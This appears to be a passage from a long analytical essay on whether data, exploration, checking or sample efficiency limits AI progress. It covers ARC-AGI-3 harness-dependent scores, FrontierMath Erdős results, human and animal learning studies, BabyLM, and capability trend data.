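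Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished, which is why it says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored only 48 percent. OpenAI benefits from a low human figure, but an average well below 100 would be expected if many testers gave up on some games. The baseline is more demanding than the average tester's performance because it is the median number of actions among people who completed the level.

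### From 0.50 to 62.7 percent

Scores on the private games rose quickly in ARC Prize's official setup, which gives every model the same minimal interface. The first figure in the table comes from the April revision of the ARC-AGI-3 paper.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

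An AI would score 0.50 percent if it finished only the opening level, at human efficiency, in about one in 13 five-level games. Claude Opus 5 scored far higher only four months later, and ARC Prize may have underestimated it. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) says there was time to test the model only at its "High" reasoning setting, although a higher one was available. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, ARC Prize's team credited the gain to stronger logical reasoning. The model translated games into algebra and, without any prompting, worked out equations for how shapes reflected.

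Models may have scored low at release partly because they have trouble with pictures. *DiG-bench* (2026), a test in which models discover the rules of text-based games by acting, notes that some ARC puzzles are inherently spatial. But ARC Prize doubts that seeing the grid was the main obstacle. Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on a variant of one public game, then 97.1 percent when it used software that researchers at Duke University had built for such games. The model could evidently read the grid well enough to play, but it needed people to supply a strategy. Their strategy didn't work for every game, as the model still scored zero on another with the same software.

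By September, Astra could find its own strategies in games it had never seen. This is strong evidence against the claim that a system whose knowledge comes mostly from passive data can't explore. It doesn't refute the narrower argument against naive data scaling, because all these models were also trained extensively after pretraining.

### Why 99.9 percent is a different measurement

OpenAI advertised a score of 99.9 percent for Astra. Both figures are real but come from different harnesses, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports them side by side. A harness is the software that shows the model each new grid, passes its moves to the game and controls what it remembers.

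The Standard harness discarded Astra's private reasoning after each move and kept only the notes Astra chose to write down, so Astra had to reconstruct anything else. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the private reasoning between moves and summarises a long history instead of cutting off the beginning.

OpenAI had already shown in July how much these features affect scores. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games with the official harness, and 38.3 percent when OpenAI retained the reasoning and summarised the history. It also wrote a sixth as much text with those changes. ARC Prize replied that a common setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports.

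Much of the press compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from two different tests, and admits that TNW's own coverage made the same mistake. On the Standard harness, the improvement was still very large, from 7.8 to 62.7 percent.

The results at different settings also suggest that memory explains most of the gap. Even with its reasoning turned off, Astra scored 96.7 percent on the Provider Adapter, far more than with maximum reasoning on the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, it did better with no reasoning (35.2 percent) than with a little (17.5 percent). A likely explanation is that visible replies carry over to the next turn but private reasoning doesn't, so a model that reasons in its replies retains more of that reasoning.

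The Standard harness is better for comparing models, but the Provider Adapter is arguably fairer for testing whether Astra can explore, since human testers also remembered what they had just been thinking. ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should manage without the extra help. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* cites researchers who go further and say that Astra's record scores rely on heavy prompt optimisation. That criticism seems weak here, because OpenAI uses the adapter's two features in its ordinary products and they contain no hints about the games.

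The gap is also relevant to whether saved notes can replace learning during training. Astra learned each game while its parameters stayed fixed, so everything it discovered had to be in the text or reasoning that the harness kept. When the harness kept enough, Astra could master a game of several levels. The harness would have to keep far more for a job that takes months.

### How efficiently Astra explored

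On the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that a frontier model that understands how a game works generally plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected efficiency to still distinguish people from AI even after AI could finish the games.

These counts include both exploring and carrying out the solution. A player that experiments a lot and then takes a short route can use the same number of actions as one that experiments little and takes a longer route. ARC Prize estimates how many actions people use to explore by comparing the best first attempt with the shortest route for someone who already knows the game. A similar comparison for Astra would show whether its advantage comes from better experiments or better planning.

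Astra showed some signs of experimenting well in a separate setup that let it run code, where it wrote a set of tools for each game. For tu93, it began with a program for navigating the maze, then added rules for combat and a model of the patrols. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened. This resembles using prediction error to guide exploration, except that Astra wrote the check itself.

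The best run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or roughly $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they tried, before bonuses.

Other developers have since reached similar scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 percent, all from November 2026. The list doesn't name the harness, but it gives GPT-6's score as 99.95 percent, which evidently isn't the Standard result. The newer scores therefore aren't comparable with GPT-6's Standard score of 62.7 percent.

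The same list suggests that a system can be good at solving puzzles without being good at exploring. In the two earlier ARC tests, the system sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change and has to infer the rule. In ARC-AGI-3, it has to gather its own examples. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5 and 81.7 percent on the earlier tests but only 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5, 78.1 and 5.81 percent on the three tests. Differences in memory settings may account for some of the gap.

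### Where the ability came from

We can't tell from the scores which stage of training taught Astra to explore. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, without saying how much each contributed. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, language models without a reasoning stage still did poorly on the first ARC test in March 2026, so pretraining alone probably isn't enough. But reinforcement learning can only build on what a model already does sometimes, which depends on pretraining. Separating the two would require running the same model on the games before and after reinforcement learning, as Yue and his co-authors did with small models on mathematics, but outsiders can't do this with Astra.

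Models may also have practised on similar games. ARC Prize thinks this happened with its earlier tests, whether or not developers intended it. While solving one of those puzzles, Gemini 3 wrote in its reasoning that 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta. ARC uses this code, but the prompt mentioned neither colours nor ARC. A developer could also have a model generate thousands of games like those in ARC-AGI-3 and train on them. Keeping the test games private makes such practice less useful but can't rule it out.

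If practice of this kind explains the scores, Astra may be good at exploring small grid games and much worse at exploring other environments. The scores would then be weaker evidence of generality. They would also show that interactive data helped, since the model would have learned to explore through practice.

### Open problems in mathematics

Solving an open mathematical problem is a stricter test than ARC-AGI-3 of whether a system can find something no one had written down, because the designer of each ARC-AGI-3 game already knew a solution.

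In August 2026, the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 conjectures for the benchmark FrontierMath Erdős. They come from a list he maintains of problems that Paul Erdős posed or studied, 652 of which were open at the time. Bloom looked for conjectures whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every step. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives each model one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. The model can't use the internet, but it has a library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

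Epoch AI tested five systems. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that one of them, Astra, solved two of the 68 problems, or 3 percent. At $300 per attempt, the whole run cost at most $20,400, or up to about $10,000 per solution. The success rate is low, but the solutions can't have been copied, because no solution to any of these problems existed in August and, as far as developers have disclosed, none of the tested models learned from text later than June.

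By the end of October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI, which released 722 mathematics manuscripts that month. According to The Next Web, an unreleased model wrote them. Epoch AI doesn't count these solutions towards any model's score, because they didn't follow the benchmark's rules. They show that AI could solve some of the problems, but not that a system could solve 17 of them for $300 each.

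Many of the manuscripts include formal proofs, which makes them easier to trust because such proofs are hard to fake. OpenAI has warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, so mathematicians will have to check those by reading them, as usual.

Even a formal proof needs some human review. After OpenAI announced in August that Astra had solved ten open problems, SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that a mathematician still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the open problem. Someone also had to judge whether the result mattered, and none of the ten had been peer reviewed yet. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom reviewed Epoch AI's formal statements in advance to confirm that they matched the original problems, and a program checks that the model proves exactly the statement it received.

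In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom objected that the model had only found published solutions that he hadn't known about. Searching the literature that well is useful, but it is different from finding a result no one has written down. The benchmark's strict dates and lack of internet access make this mistake much less likely.

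### Who chose the questions

In all these cases, people decided what the models worked on. Bloom picked the conjectures, and OpenAI gave Astra the open problems it solved. In Yiding Jiang's terms, the models chose their paths through worlds that people had chosen.

Choosing the question may be a large part of the achievement. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, cites a commentator who says that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable have since proved one of Astra's ten results in their ordinary chat interfaces. That result was the existence of non-sofic groups, algebraic structures that can't be approximated by finite ones in a certain sense. thezvi thinks the barrier is often just asking the right question and letting the model work on it. The other models had an advantage, though, because whoever asked them already knew that the problem was within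 reach of AI.

People also have to build the checks. Epoch AI's *Open Problems* is another collection of unsolved problems, each with a program that checks whether a proposed answer is right. Its main cost is paying mathematicians to write the problems and programs. Once a check exists, though, a model can use it thousands of times for very little money.

Mathematical discoveries are also weaker evidence about the limits of passive data than they seem. A new proof may take enormous skill to find, but like the mate in five, it follows from what is already in the training text, so finding it requires no new observations. The rules of an ARC game, by contrast, don't follow from anything a model has read, so it has to discover them by acting. But those games are simple enough that most people who finish one do so in minutes. Neither kind of test covers hard problems whose answers depend on new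 observations, as problems in a laboratory usually do.

### When feedback is slow

Discoveries in biology are much harder to judge, as one claim shows. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to the New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, Claude had access to people's laboratory results and may have contributed mainly by interpreting them. This could still be valuable, but it wouldn't be evidence that an AI system can find things out by choosing its own experiments.

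*ARC-AGI-3* argues that current reasoning models can automate a field only if the pretrained model contains enough knowledge of the field and the field provides exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. A game provides this feedback because the next level appears when the player wins. A failed reaction gives a chemist less exact feedback, because the chemist may not know whether the idea was wrong or the sample was contaminated.

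The delay between an action and its result matters too. Suppose a system needs 200 actions to learn how something new works, and each action depends on the result of the previous one. In a turn-based game, the only delay is the system's own thinking time. If each action is a cell culture that takes two days, the same 200 actions take more than a year.

Noise increases the number of trials needed. ARC Prize notes that its games are deterministic, so pressing a key once shows what it does in that situation. If cell cultures were as noisy as the tests in the alloy example, the system would need 25 cultures for each action, or 5,000 in total instead of 200. It could grow the repeats side by side, so they would cost more money but take little extra time.

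Robots get feedback faster, but their mistakes can be permanent. A robot can't undo dropping a glass the way an ARC player can undo a move in some games. Trying unfamiliar actions to see what they do is therefore a much worse strategy for a robot. Small movement errors can also build up in ways that have no equivalent in a grid game.

Halving the number of experiments would matter far more in a laboratory, where each one can be slow or expensive, than in a game, so Astra's efficiency could be very useful there if it carried over. The mixed results that Samiei, Yiu and their colleagues got from language models are a reason to doubt that it would. A more direct test would be to give an AI system and a group of chemists the same small number of experiments on an unstudied reaction, then compare how well each predicts the next result.

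## What human and animal learning shows

Giving people and an AI system the same few experiments would test their sample efficiency, or how much each learns from a given amount of data. People seem far more sample-efficient than language models, at least with language. They become generally intelligent after taking in a tiny fraction of the text that a model trains on.

### How much data people take in

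Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 18 years of twelve-hour days, that comes to about 160 million words, or 200 million tokens. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, about 165,000 times as many.

The amount varies a lot between people. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, gives rough upper and lower bounds:

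| | Words by age 5 | Words by age 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Little language at home, no reading | 6 million | 30 million |
| A lot of language at home | 60 million | 200 million |
| The same, plus two or three books a week | | 400 million |

V4-Pro's training data is about 26 trillion words, 66,000 times the highest of these figures and 880,000 times the lowest figure for a 20-year-old. Yet Frank points out that even a child who hears little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

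These counts include only language. Patel estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens through all the senses by adulthood. V4-Pro would still have roughly 100 to 3,000 times as much data as a person.

Yann LeCun's estimate that a four-year-old has seen 50 times as much data as a language model gets from text reverses the comparison. The data scientist Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, sets out the arithmetic. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and each eye sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. At 10 bytes per fibre per second, the total is

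16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 10 ≈ 10^15 bytes

LeCun has since lowered his ratio of a child's visual data to text from 50 to about 1. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he now puts both the internet's text and the child's visual data at about 10^14 bytes. Assuming one byte per fibre per second instead of ten would produce the lower figure for the child.

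Even 10^14 bytes would be about 25 trillion tokens at 4 bytes each, far more than Patel allows for a whole childhood. Much of what a child sees is redundant, since a room looks almost the same from one second to the next. Patel gives most of this redundant input little weight, whereas LeCun thinks the redundancy lets a system learn from video without labels.

People draw three different conclusions from these numbers, and more than one could be true. If only language counts as data, humans learn from very little of it, so they must have a better learning algorithm than models do. If sensory input counts too, humans have plenty of data, and models lack the right kind. If evolution did the equivalent of pretraining, a count that starts at birth misses most of the data.

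### A better learning algorithm

Patel thinks that people learn in a more efficient way, and that larger networks will not close the gap. His argument uses the Chinchilla law. In a compute-optimal run, the loss from limited network size is β/α times the loss from limited data. An infinitely large network removes the first of these, so it can reach the same total loss with less data:

B/D_new^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

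D_new = D × (1 + β/α)^(−1/β)

With the published constants, the network needs about 8.5 times less data, which Patel rounds to ten. The corrected constants give a factor of about 7. Both reductions are far too small to explain a gap of tens of thousands.

Readers of Patel's essay raised two good objections. One was that people would probably predict the next token much worse than models do, so loss is an unfair measure of human sample efficiency. The other, similar to Gwern's point about small drops in loss, was that such a drop might greatly improve the ability to learn from a few examples. Both objections weaken the calculation, but models still take in much more data than people do.

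Patel also argues that people need much less data and teaching than models do for the skills they learn later. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that, even with 16 years of earlier physical experience included, this is at least a thousand times less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed for their self-driving models. An educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn a new programming language, but AI developers pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for each skill they want a model to have.

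But trained models can sometimes learn quickly. Astra worked out unfamiliar games within a single session, usually in fewer actions than the human baseline. This suggests that the gap between models and people is smaller for some new skills than Patel's examples imply. Astra could do this only after an enormous amount of training, though, so the result doesn't show that a model could learn like a person from the start.

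In *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI*, Goedecke summarises Gwern's proposal that the existing algorithm might be good enough if developers used it differently. The proposal relies on grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, suddenly learns the general rule behind them. Researchers have seen this on simple arithmetic. Gwern compares the brain to a very large network trained on little data, and suggests training a model with about 100 trillion parameters on a small dataset for long enough to cause grokking. Patel estimates that the brain has about 100 trillion synapses and that current leading models have perhaps 5 trillion parameters.

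If Gwern is right, neither the amount of text nor the lack of interaction is the main problem. Nobody appears to have tried Gwern's idea, though Goedecke mentions a test with a 9-billion-parameter model that produced no big improvement. Gwern could reply that such a model is far too small. That may be true, but then we would learn little from a failure at any affordable size.

### What the senses contribute

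Patel and Goedecke both point out that people born blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else, which is a problem for the claim that people are intelligent because of their rich sensory data.

Learning in blind children is an especially serious difficulty for LeCun's calculation, which counts only what comes through the eyes. A child born blind gets almost none of those 10^14 bytes and still learns to reason, talk and plan. But the same child hears, touches things and moves around, and even people who are both deaf and blind learn through touch. The evidence therefore shows that people can learn without sight or hearing, but not that a child could learn without any senses.

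Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million language tokens. This is doubtful as a general claim, because signed conversation conveys ideas about as fast as speech. However, many deaf children with hearing parents get very little language they can perceive in their first years, and this often causes lasting difficulties with language. This suggests that people need some minimum amount of language early in life, even if that amount is tiny compared with a model's training data.

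One experiment used a real child's sights and sounds as training data. Researchers at New York University trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera on a baby's head, according to Scientific American. The network learned to match the words it heard to what was in view. Asked to pick the picture that went with a word, it was right about 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing, as Science News reports in *How do babies learn words?*

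That is impressive for about five waking days' worth of data, and the network did not need to interact with anything. However, the recording reflected the baby's own choices about where to look and what to pick up. Matching words to everyday objects is also a very small part of general intelligence. Evan Kidd, a language researcher who commented on the work, called such results existence proofs, meaning that they show one way children might learn words, but not that children do learn them that way.

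### What evolution could have supplied

Counting only what a person learns after birth may be unfair to models. They start from random parameters, while the human brain was shaped by billions of years of evolution. Frank lists this evolved starting point among the main candidate explanations for why people need less data than models. Some psychologists think babies are born with basic knowledge of objects and of other people's actions, which would speed up everything they learn later.

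Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold a pretrained network. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, but its roughly 3 billion letters need only 2 bits each, or about 0.75 gigabytes in total. The parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. He thinks that evolution found good settings and goals for learning, and that the equivalent of training the parameters still happens during a person's life.

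He is right that the genome can't contain a list of connection strengths. But at 0.75 gigabytes, the genome is about as large as a person's language input, which comes to 0.8 gigabytes for 200 million tokens at 4 bytes each. Only some of the genome relates to the brain, though.

A small amount of the right knowledge can also replace a lot of data. The engineer in the alloy example can find the cracking point in ten tests because she knows that the alloy cracks at every temperature above some threshold. Without that one fact, she would learn almost nothing from ten tests about the temperatures she hadn't tried.

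This account has more trouble explaining how people learn skills that evolution can't have prepared them for, such as programming, which they can learn from a few books and some practice. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun denies that human intelligence is general and describes it as specialised for survival, pointing out that a $30 gadget can beat us at chess. But people learn many useful skills that played no part in survival. If evolution helps with those, it must have supplied something broad, such as a good way of learning. In that case, the claim that evolution did the pretraining is hard to distinguish from the claim that people have a better algorithm.

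### Language models with a child's amount of text

The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, is a contest to train the best language model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) say that children need fewer than 100 million words to acquire language, and that large language models typically use 1,000 to 10,000 times more.

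The models do fairly well on ordinary grammar. The main test, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, and a model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026), the best scores are 81 percent with 10 million words of training text and 86 percent with 100 million. Individual people score close to 90 percent, and guessing would score 50. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) also found that models trained on child-sized datasets learn a wide range of grammatical constructions.

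Rarer constructions are harder to learn. To turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker moves the second "is" to the front. A learner that relied on word order alone might move the first one. Children get this right, but Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 models trained on up to 50 million words barely beat chance on tests of question formation.

GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children got the same score on the BLiMP grammar benchmark as models trained on 4.3 million words of Wikipedia. So transcripts of what children hear don't seem to be better than ordinary text for learning grammar, although a transcript leaves out the tone of voice, the gestures and the objects in the room.

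Meaning is also harder for these models than grammar. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts from individual children aged 6 to 36 months. With more data, the models improved acceptably on grammar, but they improved more slowly on meaning and world knowledge than models trained on synthetic text did.

The most important failure is in learning new tasks, because a model that can't learn one from a few examples is a long way from general intelligence, even if its grammar is good. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) wanted to test models by putting instructions or examples in the prompt, but gave up because the models could not reliably learn from them. They cite earlier work in which the internal mechanisms for learning from a prompt appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least twelve times what Patel says a person takes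 in by adulthood.

Bazin and colleagues leave open the possibility that the remaining gap can be closed. The models are small (one of the strongest has about 120 million parameters), and better training methods can get several times as much out of the same text. Models may eventually match human grammar. But training a generally intelligent network on 100 million words would take a much larger advance than any the contest has produced so far.

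### Whether it matters who is in control

LeCun describes babies of about eight months who sit in high chairs and throw one toy after another on the floor. He sees this as an experiment to test whether everything falls. It does look like exploration, but a baby who only watched other people drop things might also learn about gravity.

The BabyLM contest added an interaction track in 2025, in which a small model could learn from a larger one that corrected or scored its writing. In the organisers' own example, a GPT-2 model whose output was corrected averaged 54.1 on a set of language tasks, compared with 55.4 for a GPT-2 model that only read text. The corrected model behaved slightly more like people on other measures. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that interaction is not yet as effective as ordinary pretraining. This is only weak evidence against interaction in general, because feedback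 on written sentences is a poor substitute for the interaction a child gets.

To test whether control itself matters, researchers have to give two learners the same experience but let only one of them decide what happens. Richard Held and Alan Hein did this in 1963 with ten pairs of kittens that they raised mostly in the dark. For three hours a day, they attached the two kittens in each pair to opposite ends of a rotating bar inside a cylinder with striped walls. One kitten could walk around. The other sat in a small carriage that copied the first one's movements, so both saw roughly the same stripes go by.

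In later tests, the kittens that had walked put out their paws when lowered towards a surface, blinked at approaching objects, and avoided the deep side of a visual cliff, a sheet of glass over a drop. The kittens that had ridden in the carriages did not put out their paws or blink, and they chose the deep side about as often as the shallow one. Held and Hein concluded that an animal has to see the effects of its own movements to learn to guide them by sight.

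Later researchers questioned how much this result shows. All the tests required a response, so a kitten that failed may have seen the drop but not known how to act on it. The carried kittens may also have stopped paying attention, since nothing they did affected what they saw. Richard Walk and his colleagues found that kittens could learn to avoid the cliff without walking around if they had interesting moving objects to watch. The carried kittens in the main group also recovered quickly, behaving normally after two days of moving freely in the light.

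Hein, Held and a colleague answered part of this criticism in 1970. In their experiment, each kitten used one eye while it walked and the other while it rode in the carriage. It could later guide its paws only with the eye it had used for walking, so general dullness or clumsiness can't explain why it failed with the other eye.

The kittens received slightly different data, though, because only the walking kitten could connect what it saw with movements it knew it was making. Part of the benefit of control may therefore come from having a record of one's actions, which a dataset can include.

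Georg Ostrovski and his colleagues at DeepMind removed that difference in 2021, in a neural network experiment modelled on Held and Hein's. One network played Atari games, and a second trained on the same stream of screens, actions and scores without choosing any actions. The second network usually played much worse. If it overestimated the value of a bad move that the first network rarely made, it could not correct the error by trying the move, whereas the first network could try the moves it overestimated and learn from the results.

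This is good evidence that control can matter even when the data is identical. But it comes from one kind of reinforcement learning, in which such errors are a known problem, not from networks that learn by predicting text.

### People who choose their own examples

A 2014 study by Doug Markant and Todd Gureckis found something similar in people. Adults learned to sort simple shapes into two categories. Some designed the shapes they wanted to see labelled, while others saw the shapes that an earlier participant had designed. When the category depended on one feature, such as size, people who designed their own shapes did better than those who saw the same shapes. When it depended on a combination of two features, designing the shapes gave no clear advantage.

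This is probably because people choose examples to test their own current guess. Someone who suspects that size matters will ask about a shape whose size is near the suspected boundary. Someone thinking about the angle of a line learns less from that shape, even though its label is just as accurate. As in knowledge-aware exploration, a good choice depends on what the learner doesn't know, so a recording of someone else's good choices is not quite as useful.

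Zi Sim and her colleagues found in 2015 that seven-year-olds also learned a sorting task better when they chose their own data. These tasks last minutes, and even people who saw someone else's examples learned a good deal. An advantage of this size would not explain how people learn from tens of thousands of times less text than a model does.

### What a developer can infer from people

People develop general intelligence without reading an internet's worth of text, so general intelligence doesn't require that much. This limits what we can conclude from the first premise, that each further gain needs more and more fresh data. The scaling laws describe the networks and training methods that researchers measured, and a more efficient learner could have a very different scaling curve. If developers found a method even a hundred times more data-efficient than current ones, the existing 60 to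 100 trillion tokens of good text would no longer look scarce.

Human learning doesn't show that present networks could learn from as little data as people do, and the BabyLM results suggest that they can't. It also doesn't show that interaction is what networks are missing, because a child differs from a language model in its learning algorithm, its inheritance and its senses as well as its control over what happens next. Studies that vary only control find benefits, but for narrow skills and over short periods.

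A developer may not need a model to learn as efficiently as people do. Patel points out that a person who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer would never be worth training, but a model can do that once and then work for millions of users. Training once for so many users makes very inefficient learning practical for common kinds of work. It helps much less with a job that keeps presenting new problems, because the examples the model would need don't exist until somebody has dealt with those problems.

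## Which bottleneck dominates

Missing examples are only one possible bottleneck for AI systems. More compute, better checks on their work, or a learning algorithm that needs less data might help more than additional examples would. A bottleneck dominates if relaxing it would improve the current system more than relaxing any other.

The dominant bottleneck can change over time. In 2020, OpenAI had more text than it used for GPT-3, so extra compute would have helped but extra text alone would not have. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that scaling works only when five things are all good enough: the training objective, the data, the network design, the procedure for adjusting parameters, and the computing infrastructure. For a long time, network designs and training procedures failed at large sizes, so building bigger networks often helped little. Once researchers fixed those problems,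 other limits began to matter more.

Which limit dominates also depends on whether we compare them by how much removing each one could help or by how much an extra dollar spent on each would help. A way to make networks learn as efficiently as people might help more than anything else, but no developer can buy one.

### Six candidates

*Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, separates three ways in which data could limit a model. A model that does a company's accounts badly may need more examples of the kind it already has (quantity), examples of the same work done better, for instance by senior accountants instead of students (quality), or examples of something its data doesn't show at all (coverage). It may, for example, have seen finished spreadsheets but never how an accountant builds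 one. Coverage here is a property of the dataset, but a model trained on data with poor coverage will usually also give good solutions a low probability.

The data might also be sufficient. A larger network, or one given more computation per answer, might do well with the same examples. The model might lack practice, because no program can distinguish good accounts from bad ones or because the model never tries the methods that work. Or its learning algorithm might learn little from examples that would be enough for a trainee.

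These explanations overlap. In mathematics, a good way to check answers makes it possible to use compute to produce training data, because a model can train on its own correct attempts. A more efficient learning algorithm would ease every shortage of data at once.

| Possible main limit | What we would expect | What we see |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Systems improve in every subject as compute grows | Overall progress is steady, but the speed-up since 2024 shows mainly in mathematics and programming |
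| Data quantity | Progress slows as developers use up the text | Progress sped up in 2024 |
| Data quality | Small models with better data match older, larger ones | Some do, but training methods improved too |
| Data coverage | Systems are weak where public data is thin | Often true, but many of these subjects also lack automatic checks |
| Exploration and checking | Progress is fastest where a program can check the answer | True of the measures that sped up, but these subjects also have a lot of data |
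| Sample efficiency | Models need far more examples than people do | True of training, but models can learn some new games in one session |

### What the capability trends show

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year after that. In a newer analysis, which uses data up to September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, while the trend for models without a reasoning stage was 6 points a year.

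Developers were using more and more of the good text during this period. If the amount of text had been the main limit, progress should have slowed. It didn't, so data quantity probably hasn't been the main bottleneck recently, though more text might still have helped. Forethought thinks the shortage of good web text did hold progress back in 2025, but that reinforcement learning and other new techniques made up for it.

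Two models from DeepSeek allow a closer comparison. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scores 133.1 on the index. DeepSeek-R1, released a month later and trained from the same pretrained model, scores 139.7. The difference equals about a year of progress at the slower rate, and it can't come from a larger network or more pretraining text. It could come from practice on problems with checkable answers, or from the extra compute R1 uses to write out long reasoning before it answers.

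Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures separately and found that progress sped up on three: the index, a combined mathematics score, and the length of task that models can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. All three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. It found no speed-up on the fourth, WeirdML, which tests machine-learning programming but allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on conditions like these.

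This pattern suggests that practice with checks caused much of the speed-up. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone unnoticed. Developers also spent money on programming and mathematics, so better data in those subjects could have produced the same pattern.

### How much of algorithmic progress is better data

Algorithmic progress means getting the same ability from less training compute. In Patel and Han's experiment, better data contributed more to this progress than the better network designs and training methods that researchers often credit. Data gave a 12-fold gain from 2019 to 2025, or about 1.5-fold a year, while designs and methods gave a 3.7-fold gain, or about 1.25-fold a year. Pretraining compute grew about fourfold a year.

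If these gains multiply, compute accounts for about 70 percent of the growth on a logarithmic scale, data for 20 percent and recipes for 10 percent. These figures are rough because the experiment was tiny and some recipes help more in large runs. They also measure only which inputs improved most in the past, and the next improvement might be easier to get from something else.

Millidge explains why better data can look like a better algorithm. A model learns common patterns first, so one trained on a raw web crawl learns forum slang and celebrity gossip long before it learns much advanced mathematics, which is rare there. A developer who fills the dataset with mathematics can get the same mathematical skill from a much smaller model. This can work even when the material is difficult. According to Millidge, good models often predict difficult mathematics better than random blog posts, because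 a proof follows a structure, while a blogger can suddenly mention a friend's name.

The index includes examples of small models catching up with larger ones. Microsoft's phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, scores 117.0, while Meta's Llama 2, released nine months earlier with 70 billion, scores 113.6. Better data is the obvious explanation, because Microsoft built its phi models around carefully selected and synthetic text. However, the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, training methods also changed, and Millidge himself suspects that developers pick data that resembles the tests.

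If much of what is counted as algorithmic progress comes from better data, forecasts that extrapolate it assume data will keep improving at the same rate. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes tests that would isolate the role of data. For example, a developer could train old and new network designs on the same text and measure how much of the gain remains at different network sizes.

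### Where models are weak

In *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, Leandro von Werra argues that AI systems are uneven in ability because their data is uneven. Programming has the richest data. By his count, people each year create 28 million public code repositories, over a billion recorded changes and 500 million merged proposals. These records include the discussions and corrections made during the work, which scientific papers mostly leave out.

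Will DePue makes a similar case in *A Stargate for Data*. He thinks pretraining and reinforcement learning are already good enough to automate most economically valuable work, so the speed of automation depends on how fast developers can collect data about that work. He is sure that leading models would be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at programming if their training covered those subjects as fully as it covers code.

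But programming also has unit tests. To see which of the two matters more, we have to look at subjects that have one without the other.

| | A program can check the result | No automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of public data | Programming: strong | Recipes, summaries and adverts: good from early on |
| Little public data | Unfamiliar puzzle games: rapid recent gains | Laboratory work and management: weak |

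A model can do well on a task that has no automatic check if it has seen enough examples. Von Werra notes, for instance, that even early language models were good at recipes and summaries. A model can also do well with little relevant data if its actions get clear feedback. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1 percent to 62.7 percent within six months, although its games share almost nothing with public text. The hardest tasks are those with neither enough examples nor clear feedback.

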